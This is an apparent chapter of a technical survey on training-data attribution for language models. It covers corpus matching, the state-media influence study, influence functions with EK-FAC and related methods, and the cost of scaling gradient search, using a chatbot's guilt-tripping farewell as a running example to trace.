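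Das and colleagues report that on OLMo-2, a filter that refused replies with high-scoring matches reduced the rate of unsafe replies from 41.8% to 14.6%. The filter may be useful, but this result doesn't show where the replies came from. Blocking replies that contain phrases from unsafe documents should reduce unsafe replies whether the model learned the phrases from those documents, learned them from others, or put them together itself.

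A match shows that the words are in the corpus. Liu and colleagues warn users of OLMoTrace not to assume that the retrieved documents caused the reply, and Gurioli and colleagues say that similarity doesn't establish memorisation. The support manual in the earlier example contained the guilt trip word for word, but training on it made the guilt trip less likely. Long matches are better evidence that the model saw the text. A model that reproduces two hundred words of an obscure letter has almost certainly seen that letter or a copy of it. But manipulative replies are often a sentence or two of everyday language, so matches for them are weaker evidence.

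### State media: from matching text to changed answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of propaganda published in *Nature*, provides much stronger evidence that a body of text influenced models. The researchers started with two collections of Chinese news, which they call "state-coordinated media". One held about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the thought of Xi Jinping.

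They looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset with 189 million Chinese documents. They broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the sequences by cosine similarity. They set the threshold for a match at 0.2, which is the similarity of two documents that each have 1,000 different sequences and share 200. To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 85.6% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant judged that this was true of 94.8%.

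About 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX matched, or 1.64%. The same method matched 0.13% of a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Among those that mention football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Most matching documents shared passages with state-coordinated articles but were not reprints of them, and only 12% came from websites that the researchers could identify as government or news sites. A search limited to a list of official websites would have missed most of the material. Similarly, a search for guilt trips that covered only relationship forums could miss most examples.

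#### Memorisation

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised text from Chinese state-coordinated media. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases characteristic of that media and 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as memorised if the character edits needed to turn it into the real ending came to less than 40% of its length. The five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for the other phrases.

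The ordinary phrases provide the comparison that TraceAlign's matches need. Waight and colleagues also checked whether the official phrases were easier to guess than the ordinary ones, and found that they were less predictable. But because the chosen phrases recur across many documents, a successful completion usually doesn't show which document a model learned from. Their conclusion that the models had probably seen state-coordinated media in training applies to a group of texts.

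#### The training experiment

Neither test shows that the text changed how models answer. For that, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They made three versions, with different documents:

- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length;
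- random documents from CulturaX that did not match state-coordinated media.

Each version then received the same English instruction training. On each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared a version's answer with that of a model that had received only the instruction training, and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted state-controlled news about the same subjects, or on random Chinese documents, also made answers more favourable, but less so. Some of the change therefore came from training on more Chinese text, and some from the state-controlled news. The remaining difference between the scripted and unscripted versions is the best evidence that the scripts themselves had an effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an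 autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random documents answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

Waight and colleagues point out that the model was trained on these articles last, and that later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be mixed with the rest of the training data. They got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they say the experiment demonstrates a plausible mechanism and that they don't know how closely it resembles the training of commercial models.

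#### The comparison of countries

If training text in a language affects answers in that language, commercial models should answer more favourably about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for other questions.

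Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions, once in the national language and once in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. In the countries with the most press freedom, the answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical. Good Authority, a political science site, reports the same pattern in a later run with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries.

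The researchers call this result correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and people there may write more favourably about their governments for reasons other than state media. However, the pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself, so the models were not just more positive in those languages. The pattern also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese in place of English. Still, only the Llama experiment changed the training text. Waight and colleagues say that no single piece of their evidence is decisive, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the evidence as a whole.

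The study measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were manipulative. A reader can dispute the claim "China is a democracy", whereas "Everyone does in the end" puts pressure on the reader while claiming little. State media is also unusually easy to find by its wording. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. English guilt trips may be plentiful, but no central author standardises their wording, and English dominates most training corpora. The five-word matching that found 3.1 million documents in CulturaX would probably miss most of these guilt trips.

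## Computing which documents made the reply more likely

Searching the corpus can't establish whether a document made the goodnight reply ("Fine, leave. Everyone does in the end.") more likely, but an influence function can estimate this from the trained model's gradients. Statisticians had used influence functions for decades before Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to large language models. (This is the technical paper behind the Anthropic summary mentioned earlier.)

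### Deriving the influence function

Suppose that training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N documents:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

If one document z, such as the memoir of a bitter marriage, gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the best parameters move from θ* to θ*(ε). Setting ε to 1/N is equivalent to adding a second copy of the memoir, and setting it to −1/N is equivalent to removing it.

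The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of its second derivatives. It describes the curvature of J, or how quickly the gradient changes with the parameters.

Let f be the measurement, in this case the log-probability of the goodnight reply. By the chain rule, it changes with ε at the rate

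I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the influence of z on the reply. The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on the memoir pushes the parameters. The inverse curvature converts that push into how far the parameters move before the rising loss on other documents stops them. The first factor, ∇f, is how much the reply's log-probability changes as each parameter changes.

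With this convention, a positive score means that extra weight on the document makes the reply more likely. Other papers measure the reply's loss instead of its log-probability, or the effect of removing a document instead of adding one. Either change alone reverses the sign, but making both restores it. Sindlinger and colleagues make both, so their formula has no minus sign but still gives helpful documents positive scores. An easy way to check a program's sign is to score the query as if it were a training document. Then −∇L equals ∇f, so the score is ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f, which should be positive.

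### An example with two parameters

A toy model has only two parameters. Raising the first makes short informal English more likely, and raising the second makes reproaches more likely. (Real parameters rarely have such clear meanings.) For the goodnight reply, ∇f = (1, 2). Document A is an archive of text messages and document B is the memoir. The curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them.

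| | A: text messages | B: memoir |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push on the parameters, −∇L | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Dot product of the push with ∇f | 4 | 4 |
| Movement per unit of ε, after dividing by the curvature | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Influence score | 1 | 4 |

The two documents tie if the curvature is ignored. With the curvature included, the archive's parameter moves only half as far as the memoir's, even though the archive pushes twice as hard. Much of the corpus contains informal English, and the loss on all that text rises steeply when the archive's parameter leaves its best value, so one more archive can't move it much. Fewer documents depend on the memoir's parameter, so the memoir can move it further.

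Grosse and colleagues compared influence scores with and without the curvature correction on an 810-million-parameter language model. The documents ranked highest by plain dot products had no noticeable relationship to the queries, while those ranked highest by the corrected scores clearly shared words with them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

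However, the correction favours anything that little other text depends on, so it would also boost an unusual idiom or a rare spelling. Subtracting the score for a control reply is therefore still worthwhile.

### Where the derivation fails

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, but neither is true of a large neural network. Many settings of the parameters can fit the training data equally well, so the loss has no curvature in some directions and H has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the curvature at the point where they stop may be negative in some directions. If the second parameter in the example had a curvature of −1, the memoir's score would be −4, and the formula would describe movement away from a maximum.

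Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this matters. They trained small networks, deleted one random training example, and trained again, repeating this for 20 examples. They then compared the actual change in loss on test data with the change that influence functions predicted. These are the correlations for networks that classify handwritten digits:

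| Network | Retrained from the original starting point | Retrained from the finished parameters | Substitute objective (described below) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few deletions each correlation is rough, but the first two columns give little reason to trust influence functions as predictions of retraining. Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to three causes:

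- Retraining from scratch may end at a different minimum, while an influence function only considers the neighbourhood of the finished parameters.
- Practical versions of the formula add a number to the curvature so that it has an inverse. This is called damping, and it keeps the parameters closer to where they were.
- If training stopped early, retraining from the finished parameters also includes the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the deleted example.

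They also tested a small language model, in which the third cause contributed most. Errors from treating the change as linear and from approximating the inverse were much smaller.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues showed that the practical formula closely approximates the answer to a different question. They replaced the training objective with one that the finished parameters, θˢ, already minimise:

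(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the predictions on document i have moved from those of the finished model. For language models, minimising it has the same effect as training on the finished model's own predictions instead of the real next tokens. The middle term gives document z its extra weight, as before. The last term is the damping, which penalises changes to the parameters themselves. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise the whole expression for each value of ε.

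When ε is zero, θˢ is the minimum no matter when training stopped, so the earlier derivation works again. It gives

I(z) = −∇fᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs changed linearly with its parameters. This curvature is never negative in any direction, so adding a positive λ to it in every direction guarantees that the resulting matrix has an inverse.

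The score now estimates how much more likely the goodnight reply would become if we adjusted the finished model to predict the memoir slightly better, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. This still measures the memoir's contribution, but only for small changes to the finished model. If the memoir helped the network form an early representation of resentment, and training on thousands of later documents built on it, the score could miss most of that contribution. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of this kind. They tested their scores against the PBRF but left open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

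Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions accurately measure something other than what people meant to measure, and that the scores are still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. I think this is a good defence of using the scores to rank documents, but it doesn't support saying that the chatbot would have answered differently without the memoir. Guilt trips probably come from a large group of documents, and adding up scores for a group requires further caution, because in Bae and colleagues' tests the error from the linear approximation grew sharply as they removed more examples.

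### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its part of the matrix alone would have 4.5 quadrillion entries. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC, approximates the matrix in a form that a computer can store and invert. Grosse and colleagues were the first to use it for influence functions.

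**Independent layers.** EK-FAC treats the curvature between weights in different layers as zero, so it can invert each layer's block separately.

**Kronecker factors.** The gradient for a weight is the activation at its input multiplied by the gradient at its output. Each curvature entry is the average product of two weight gradients. If activations and output gradients are independent, this equals the average product of the two activations multiplied by the average product of the two output gradients. The layer's curvature is then approximately A ⊗ S, where A describes how the inputs vary together, S describes how the output gradients vary together, and ⊗ (the Kronecker product) multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. In the example layer, A has 17 million entries and S has 268 million. Inverting A and S separately gives the inverse of A ⊗ S.

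A curvature matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and an amount of curvature along each one, called its eigenvalue. Plain K-FAC calculates the eigenvalues by multiplying those of A by those of S. EK-FAC keeps the same eigenvectors but corrects the eigenvalues by measuring the curvature along each eigenvector from the model's gradients.

The correction offsets some of the error from treating a document's tokens as independent. For 512 tokens, the curvature along a direction is 512 times that of one token if their gradients are unrelated, and 512² (about 262,000) times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammar may be closer to the first case and those related to a document's overall topic closer to the second. I expect a reproachful tone that lasts a whole page to behave more like a topic.

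EK-FAC adds a damping term, λ, to every eigenvalue before inverting the curvature matrix. Without it, the inverse would multiply the gradient component along a direction with a curvature of 0.001 by 1,000, and noise could dominate the ranking. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue.

Using this approximation, the program multiplies the reply's gradient by the inverse curvature once, then takes the dot product of the result with each document's gradient. Calculating all the document gradients still requires a lot of computation, even with filtering and compression.

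EK-FAC's assumption that layers are independent can give a score the wrong sign. Suppose the two parameters in the example are in different layers, and the entries linking them in the curvature matrix are 1 instead of 0. When the text messages raise the first parameter, lowering the second by the same amount now gives the best fit to the rest of the corpus. The parameters move by (4/3, −4/3), and the archive's score becomes −4/3. The archive now makes the goodnight reply less likely, but EK-FAC would still give it a score of 1.

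Some evidence suggests that such errors are not usually serious. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA, a much slower iterative method that doesn't assume independent layers. The two methods matched the PBRF about equally well, both on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model, and both did better than plain dot products. The eigenvalue correction may matter less than the other steps. Sindlinger and colleagues, who worked with compressed gradients, found that it did not clearly improve their results and used K-FAC.

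Other methods avoid inverting the matrix. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) samples parameter settings near those of the trained model and estimates how the document's loss and the measurement vary together across those samples.

Influence can also be calculated in reverse, by adjusting the model towards the goodnight reply and measuring how much the loss on each training document falls. The formula is symmetric, so if the adjustment is small and scaled by the inverse curvature, the memoir's loss falls in proportion to its influence score. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, take ten steps towards a reply and ten steps away from it, using a simpler curvature estimate that treats every parameter separately. They then rank training passages by the absolute difference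 in loss between the two resulting models. This needs no gradients for the training passages, but it mixes documents that made the reply more likely with documents that made it less likely. Keeping the sign of the difference would separate the two groups, which matters when tracing a guilt trip.

### Following the training run

TracIn, a method from 2020, drops the curvature and uses checkpoints from training:

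TracIn(z) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇f(θₖ) · (−∇L(z, θₖ))

Here θₖ are the parameters at checkpoint k, and ηₖ is the step size. Each term estimates how much a training step on document z at checkpoint k would raise the reply's log-probability. If the gradients in the two-parameter example stayed the same throughout training, the archive and the memoir would tie at every checkpoint and therefore overall.

Later training can undo a step's effect. With a step size of 0.1, training once on either document raises the reply's log-probability by 0.4. Each later step on the rest of the corpus shrinks the change in the first parameter to 60% of its previous size and the change in the second to 90%. After ten of these steps, the archive's contribution has fallen to 0.002 and the memoir's to 0.14.

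If the extra weight on a document applies at every step of a long run, these fading contributions add up to 1 for the archive and 4 for the memoir, which match their influence scores. In this simple case, the inverse curvature summarises how much of each push survives later training. A document's position in the training run also matters, but an influence function calculated at the end of training can't account for it.

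Unrolled differentiation tracks how each parameter update affects all the later training steps. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it normally has to store the parameters from every step. As of 2024, its largest known exact application was to a model with about 300,000 parameters.

#### SOURCE

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a version called SOURCE that needs less computation. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each one, estimating them from a few checkpoints. The experiments used six checkpoints and models with up to 120 million parameters. With EK-FAC, using six checkpoints takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary influence calculation. Treating the whole run as one segment gives approximately the ordinary formula,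 with λ equal to 1 divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps, so SOURCE also provides a reason for choosing a particular amount of damping.

This method is attractive for chatbots because it can treat pretraining and post-training as separate segments. Suppose that the memoir was in the pretraining data. For each direction, SOURCE multiplies the memoir's effect by

exp(−step size × number of post-training steps × curvature of the post-training loss)

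If the step size times the number of post-training steps is 1, 37% of a pretraining document's effect survives in a direction with a curvature of 1, and 99% survives in a direction with a curvature of 0.01. So if the post-training loss hardly depends on how a chatbot says goodbye, the model could keep almost all of a tendency it learned in pretraining to reproach users for leaving.

#### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact effect of document weights on a measurement by differentiating the measurement backwards through the entire training run. It holds the starting parameters and data order fixed, so the result applies to one particular model, while SOURCE estimates an average over possible runs. Someone asking why a particular chatbot produced a particular guilt-tripping reply would probably want the result for that model.

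To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model trained on instruction data, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change to a document's weight should roughly double the effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, but developers can often construct a similar one that is. If they have already trained a model with a procedure that isn't smooth, the calculation might therefore have to use a slightly different model.

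The method also needs a separate pass through the whole training run for every measurement, and each pass takes an amount of computation comparable to training itself. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate scores for many replies from fewer passes, because one pass can calculate the scores for any weighted combination of replies. One pass is therefore enough for the average of thirty guilt-tripping farewells, or for the difference between the goodnight reply and its control. But even one pass through the pretraining of a large model takes more computation than most researchers have, and Chen and colleagues tested their language model method at 92 million parameters.

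| Method | Needed from training | What the score estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn | Some checkpoints | The immediate effect of training steps on the document |
| EK-FAC influence | The finished model and training text for estimating curvature | The effect of adjusting the finished model to fit the document slightly better |
| SOURCE | Some checkpoints and the step sizes | The document's effect on the final model, averaged over possible runs |
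| MAGIC | The whole run, including data order | The document's effect on this particular final model |

For pretraining corpora, EK-FAC influence is currently the most practical compromise of the four, because it includes curvature and needs only the finished model.

### Splitting a score by layer and token

EK-FAC's independent layers make it possible to split a document's influence score into one part for each layer. The document's gradient is also a sum over its tokens, so we can split the score again:

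I(z) = Σ over layers ℓ, Σ over tokens t, of −∇f_ℓᵀ (G_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ ∇L_ℓ,t

The result is a grid of numbers that add up to the score. Adding the numbers across layers for each token gives a heatmap of the document, which can help a reader find the important passage in a long memoir.

Such a heatmap is easy to misread. The training update at a token comes from predicting the next one, so the highlight appears one token early. In an example from Grosse and colleagues, a document containing "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", but the highlighted word is "President". Similarly, if the memoir contains "Go on, leave", a highlight on the comma would mean that learning to predict "leave" mattered.

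Even after allowing for this shift, the highlighted token may not be the cause. The gradient at a token depends on all the earlier tokens and on predictions later in the passage. If the network collects information about a sentence's mood at its full stop, the full stop could have the largest number in the heatmap, even though changing "leave" to "stay" would affect the score much more.

One can instead ask what would happen if a token were erased. Grosse and colleagues consider two ways to do this. Erasing the token as a target drops its term from the loss, while erasing it as an input replaces its internal representation with zeros. They weren't satisfied with the second method, since zeros are not equivalent to a missing word. They also learned little from the signs of individual tokens' values. It seems best to use the heatmap to choose a passage, then rewrite that passage and recalculate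 the document's score.

The heatmap can also reveal suspicious scores. Documents whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues flagged these as spurious, though they don't know whether such scores are errors or real effects.

### What the 2023 calculation left out

Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only through the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. They treated the attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens, as fixed. The perceptrons hold most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. But a guilt trip depends on the relation between the user's goodbye and the chatbot's answer. If training on a novel helped the model connect the two by changing its attention weights, the calculation would leave out that part of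 the novel's influence.

They also left out all post-training. Many of their queries came from conversations with an AI assistant, but they calculated the scores on pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant. The scores can therefore help explain how a model became able to produce a reply before post-training, but not why the assistant later gave that reply rather than another.

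## Running the computation over a pretraining corpus

An influence calculation needs one gradient for the goodnight reply ("Fine, leave. Everyone does in the end.") and one for each document in the corpus. Computing a document's gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, as in training, so scoring a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining the model.

### What a full pass costs

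For each token, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and a backward pass takes about twice as many. So

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this arithmetic, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 2.5 × 10²³ operations for a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Olmo 3's. It needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ for 10,000 candidate documents of 512 tokens each, less than a millionth as many.

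In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) computed gradients for 2.2 million examples with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which took about 68 hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor (GPU). The examples had at most 1,024 tokens each, so the GPU processed no more than about 9,300 tokens per second. At that speed, 6 trillion tokens would take one GPU 20 years, or a thousand GPUs just over a week.

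Saving the raw gradients for later queries is impractical. One gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of a billion documents would take 14 million terabytes. Grosse and colleagues add that loading a gradient from disk takes longer than computing it again.

### Scoring fewer documents

Grosse and colleagues first tried a keyword filter, TF-IDF. Their version resembles BM25 but ignores how often a word occurs in a document. They then computed influence for only the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences.

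Like BM25, the filter would miss the novel in which a father makes the same reproach in different words, even though the novel could have a very high influence score. Grosse and colleagues warn that the filter hides some of the most interesting cases, in which a model generalises between texts that are related only abstractly. The filter also makes queries hard to compare. If the guilt trip and its control ("Of course. Talk soon.") have different top documents, the cause may be the filter and not the model. Scoring both replies on the combined set of candidate documents avoids this second problem.

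Random sampling has no bias towards shared wording. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used it in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* to study which kinds of text moved Pythia models towards their final parameters. They drew 1,000 of the sequences the model had processed between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. They found that literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and technology contributed more later.

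A sample like this can show whether novels or forums contribute more to guilt trips, but it is a poor way to find a particular memoir. Most of the intervals contained about a million sequences, so each sequence had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being selected. Rare kinds of text need a separate quota. To compare subjects, Nishida and colleagues drew 100 sequences from each of 26 domains so that common domains wouldn't dominate the sample.

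### Sharing gradients among queries

A document's gradient doesn't depend on the reply under study, so the program can compute it once and compare it with the gradients of thirty guilt-tripping farewells and all their controls before moving on to the next document. Keeping all of those query gradients in memory is difficult because each is as large as the model.

Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients. Each layer's gradient is a matrix, and after correcting it for curvature, they approximated it by the product of two thin matrices, one with 32 columns and the other with 32 rows. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this reduces 67 million numbers to about 655,000. Before the curvature correction, the rank of a gradient matrix (the number of columns and rows that such a product needs to be exact) can't exceed the number of tokens in the query, so the gradient for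 a short reply compresses well. The correction removes this guarantee, but on their 52-billion-parameter model, scores from the compressed gradients still correlated closely with scores from the full gradients.

This approach loses little accuracy, but researchers have to choose all the queries in advance. If they think of a better control after reading the results, they have to run another pass over the corpus.

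### LoGra: compressing the documents instead

Compressing the document gradients and saving them makes later queries cheap. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, introduced a method for this called LoGra. It works layer by layer:

1. The model processes a training sequence forwards and backwards. For each token, this gives a list of activations entering the layer and a list of gradients at its output.
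2. LoGra multiplies each list by a fixed random matrix that shortens it, for example from 4,096 and 16,384 numbers to 64 each.
3. It multiplies every number in one short list by every number in the other, and adds up the results over all tokens. The layer's gradient now has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers instead of 67 million.
4. It saves these numbers and estimates the curvature in the same compressed space.
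5. For a query, it compresses the gradient in the same way, applies the inverse curvature, and takes the dot product with every saved gradient.

Random projections preserve dot products on average, with errors that shrink as the compressed lists get longer. LoGra shortens the two lists separately, so it never forms the full gradient and needs only small random matrices. Choe and colleagues calculate that for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 compressed dimensions, these matrices take up about 1 gigabyte, whereas a single matrix for the whole gradient would need 128 terabytes.

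The LoGra paper tests the method with Llama3-8B-Instruct on a billion tokens of web text. One A100 GPU processed 4,696 tokens per second, or about 59 hours for the whole set. The paper estimates that comparing 256 queries with this text would take 11,300 GPU-hours with EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients. At the speed reported for LoGra's comparisons, the same job would take under two hours once the gradients are on disk.

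The saved gradients took up 3.5 terabytes, or about 3,500 bytes per token, compared with four or five bytes for a token of English text. At that rate, 6 trillion tokens would need 21,000 terabytes. Choe and colleagues say that storage, not computation, limited their experiment. They also had to assume that Llama 3 had trained on most of this text, since its training data isn't public.

### TrackStar: searching a whole corpus

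Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided that uncertainty by training their own models on C4, a public collection of web text. Their largest had 8 billion parameters. They then searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) without a filter, using a method called TrackStar:

1. It computes each passage's gradient for all parameters except the token embeddings.
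2. It divides each entry by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the training algorithm had already estimated. This prevents a few unusual parameters from dominating.
3. It groups the 32 layers into eight blocks, separates attention from perceptron weights, and projects each of the 16 parts onto 64 × 64 numbers. That makes 65,536 numbers per passage.
4. It corrects for curvature, giving extra weight to directions that the queries have in common so that the correction shrinks them.
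5. It scales each result to unit length and saves it. The score is the dot product of the query's list with the passage's.

A billion documents stored this way, with two bytes per number, would take about 131 terabytes. Chang and colleagues' index took 87 terabytes for about a third as many passages, which is consistent with four bytes per number. They couldn't use more dimensions because of memory limits, although the 8-billion-parameter model's results were still improving as dimensions were added.

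The queries were 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, Chang and colleagues used another language model to judge whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated it. They also trained the finished model for one step on each of the ten passages separately and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
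| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| Gecko (embedding search) | 82.6% | +0.54 points |
| TrackStar without steps 4 and 5 | 1.5% | +0.04 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

Passages that state a fact usually contain the names in the question and answer, so BM25, which matches exact words, was better at finding them. TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the prediction, because a passage can make an answer more likely without stating it. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage was about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw, which has a similar sentence form but doesn't mention Disney. Other passages seemed to reinforce a common answer, or a link between a first name and a country.

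Some results looked like noise. For example, the top passage for a query about the city where Cadillac was formed was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. Long or repetitive passages also sometimes ranked too high, perhaps because many weakly relevant sentences add up.

The one-step test somewhat favours TrackStar because it measures the effect of one more training step at the end of training, which is almost what the gradient predicts. If the model learned a fact thoroughly much earlier, another passage stating it will change little, even if such passages taught it the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest this saturation as one reason TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for very common facts. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, when the model already answered correctly, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability 2.2 times as much as sentences known to state the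 fact, compared with only 1.3 times as much when it answered wrongly. So TrackStar's advantage is real, but part of it probably reflects what the model still has to learn.

The Wikipedia test also shows that a method can work on a small set and fail on a large one. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 (out of 1) when ranking about 300 candidate sentences per fact. With 19.6 million candidates, its score fell to 0.001. A method that finds a planted example of guilt-tripping among a few hundred documents may therefore fail on a pretraining corpus.

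Step 4 needs a change for the goodnight reply. Chang and colleagues wanted to suppress the question template that their queries shared. Thirty guilt-tripping farewells would all contain a guilt trip, so using them in this step would suppress what the researcher wants to trace. Chang and colleagues note that any set of examples can define what to suppress, so the researcher could use plain farewells instead. These would reduce the weight of saying goodbye while leaving most of the guilt trip intact.

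### LoRIF: smaller files and more dimensions

LoRIF, the method that Li and colleagues tested on Olmo 3, starts from the same compressed matrices as LoGra and compresses them again. In its cheapest version, it replaces each matrix with the product of one column and one row, so a 64 × 64 matrix takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. It then finds the r directions along which the saved gradients vary most, and keeps curvature only for those. With g for the query's compressed gradient and d for the document's, the score is

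I ≈ (1/λ) × [g · d − Σᵢ sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ) × (vᵢ · g)(vᵢ · d)]

Here vᵢ is one of the r directions, sᵢ² is the curvature along it, and λ is the damping. The first term is a dot product. The sum removes most of the agreement along high-curvature directions, such as those for ordinary informal English, and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

For Olmo 3, compressing a matrix to one column and one row retains only 31 to 39% of its squared size. But the space saved allows many more starting dimensions, and Li and colleagues found that this more than makes up for the loss. They compared methods by training for one step on the top-ranked examples, as in Chang and colleagues' test but with all the examples in one batch. With the same number of starting dimensions as LoGra, LoRIF needed a twentieth of the storage and scored slightly worse (0.50 against 0.55). With 64 times as many, it scored 0.99 and still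 used less than half of LoGra's storage.

| Method | Model | Text | Saved gradients | Time to build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoGra | Llama 3, 8 billion | 1 billion tokens of web text | 3.5 TB | About 59 hours on one A100 (arithmetic) |
| TrackStar | Chang and colleagues' model, 8 billion | 160 billion tokens of web text | 87 TB | Not reported |
| LoRIF | Olmo 3, 7 billion | 2.2 million fine-tuning examples | 0.09 to 0.7 TB | 68 to 72 hours on one H200 |
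| LoRIF | Apertus, 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | 0.36 to 1.4 TB | 186 to 200 hours on two H200s |

Li and colleagues have not tested LoRIF on a pretraining corpus. At the smallest size they used for Olmo 3, the compressed gradients for 6 trillion tokens would take up about 230 terabytes, which a large laboratory can store. The 20 GPU-years of gradient calculations would still be necessary, because LoRIF compresses a gradient only after computing it.

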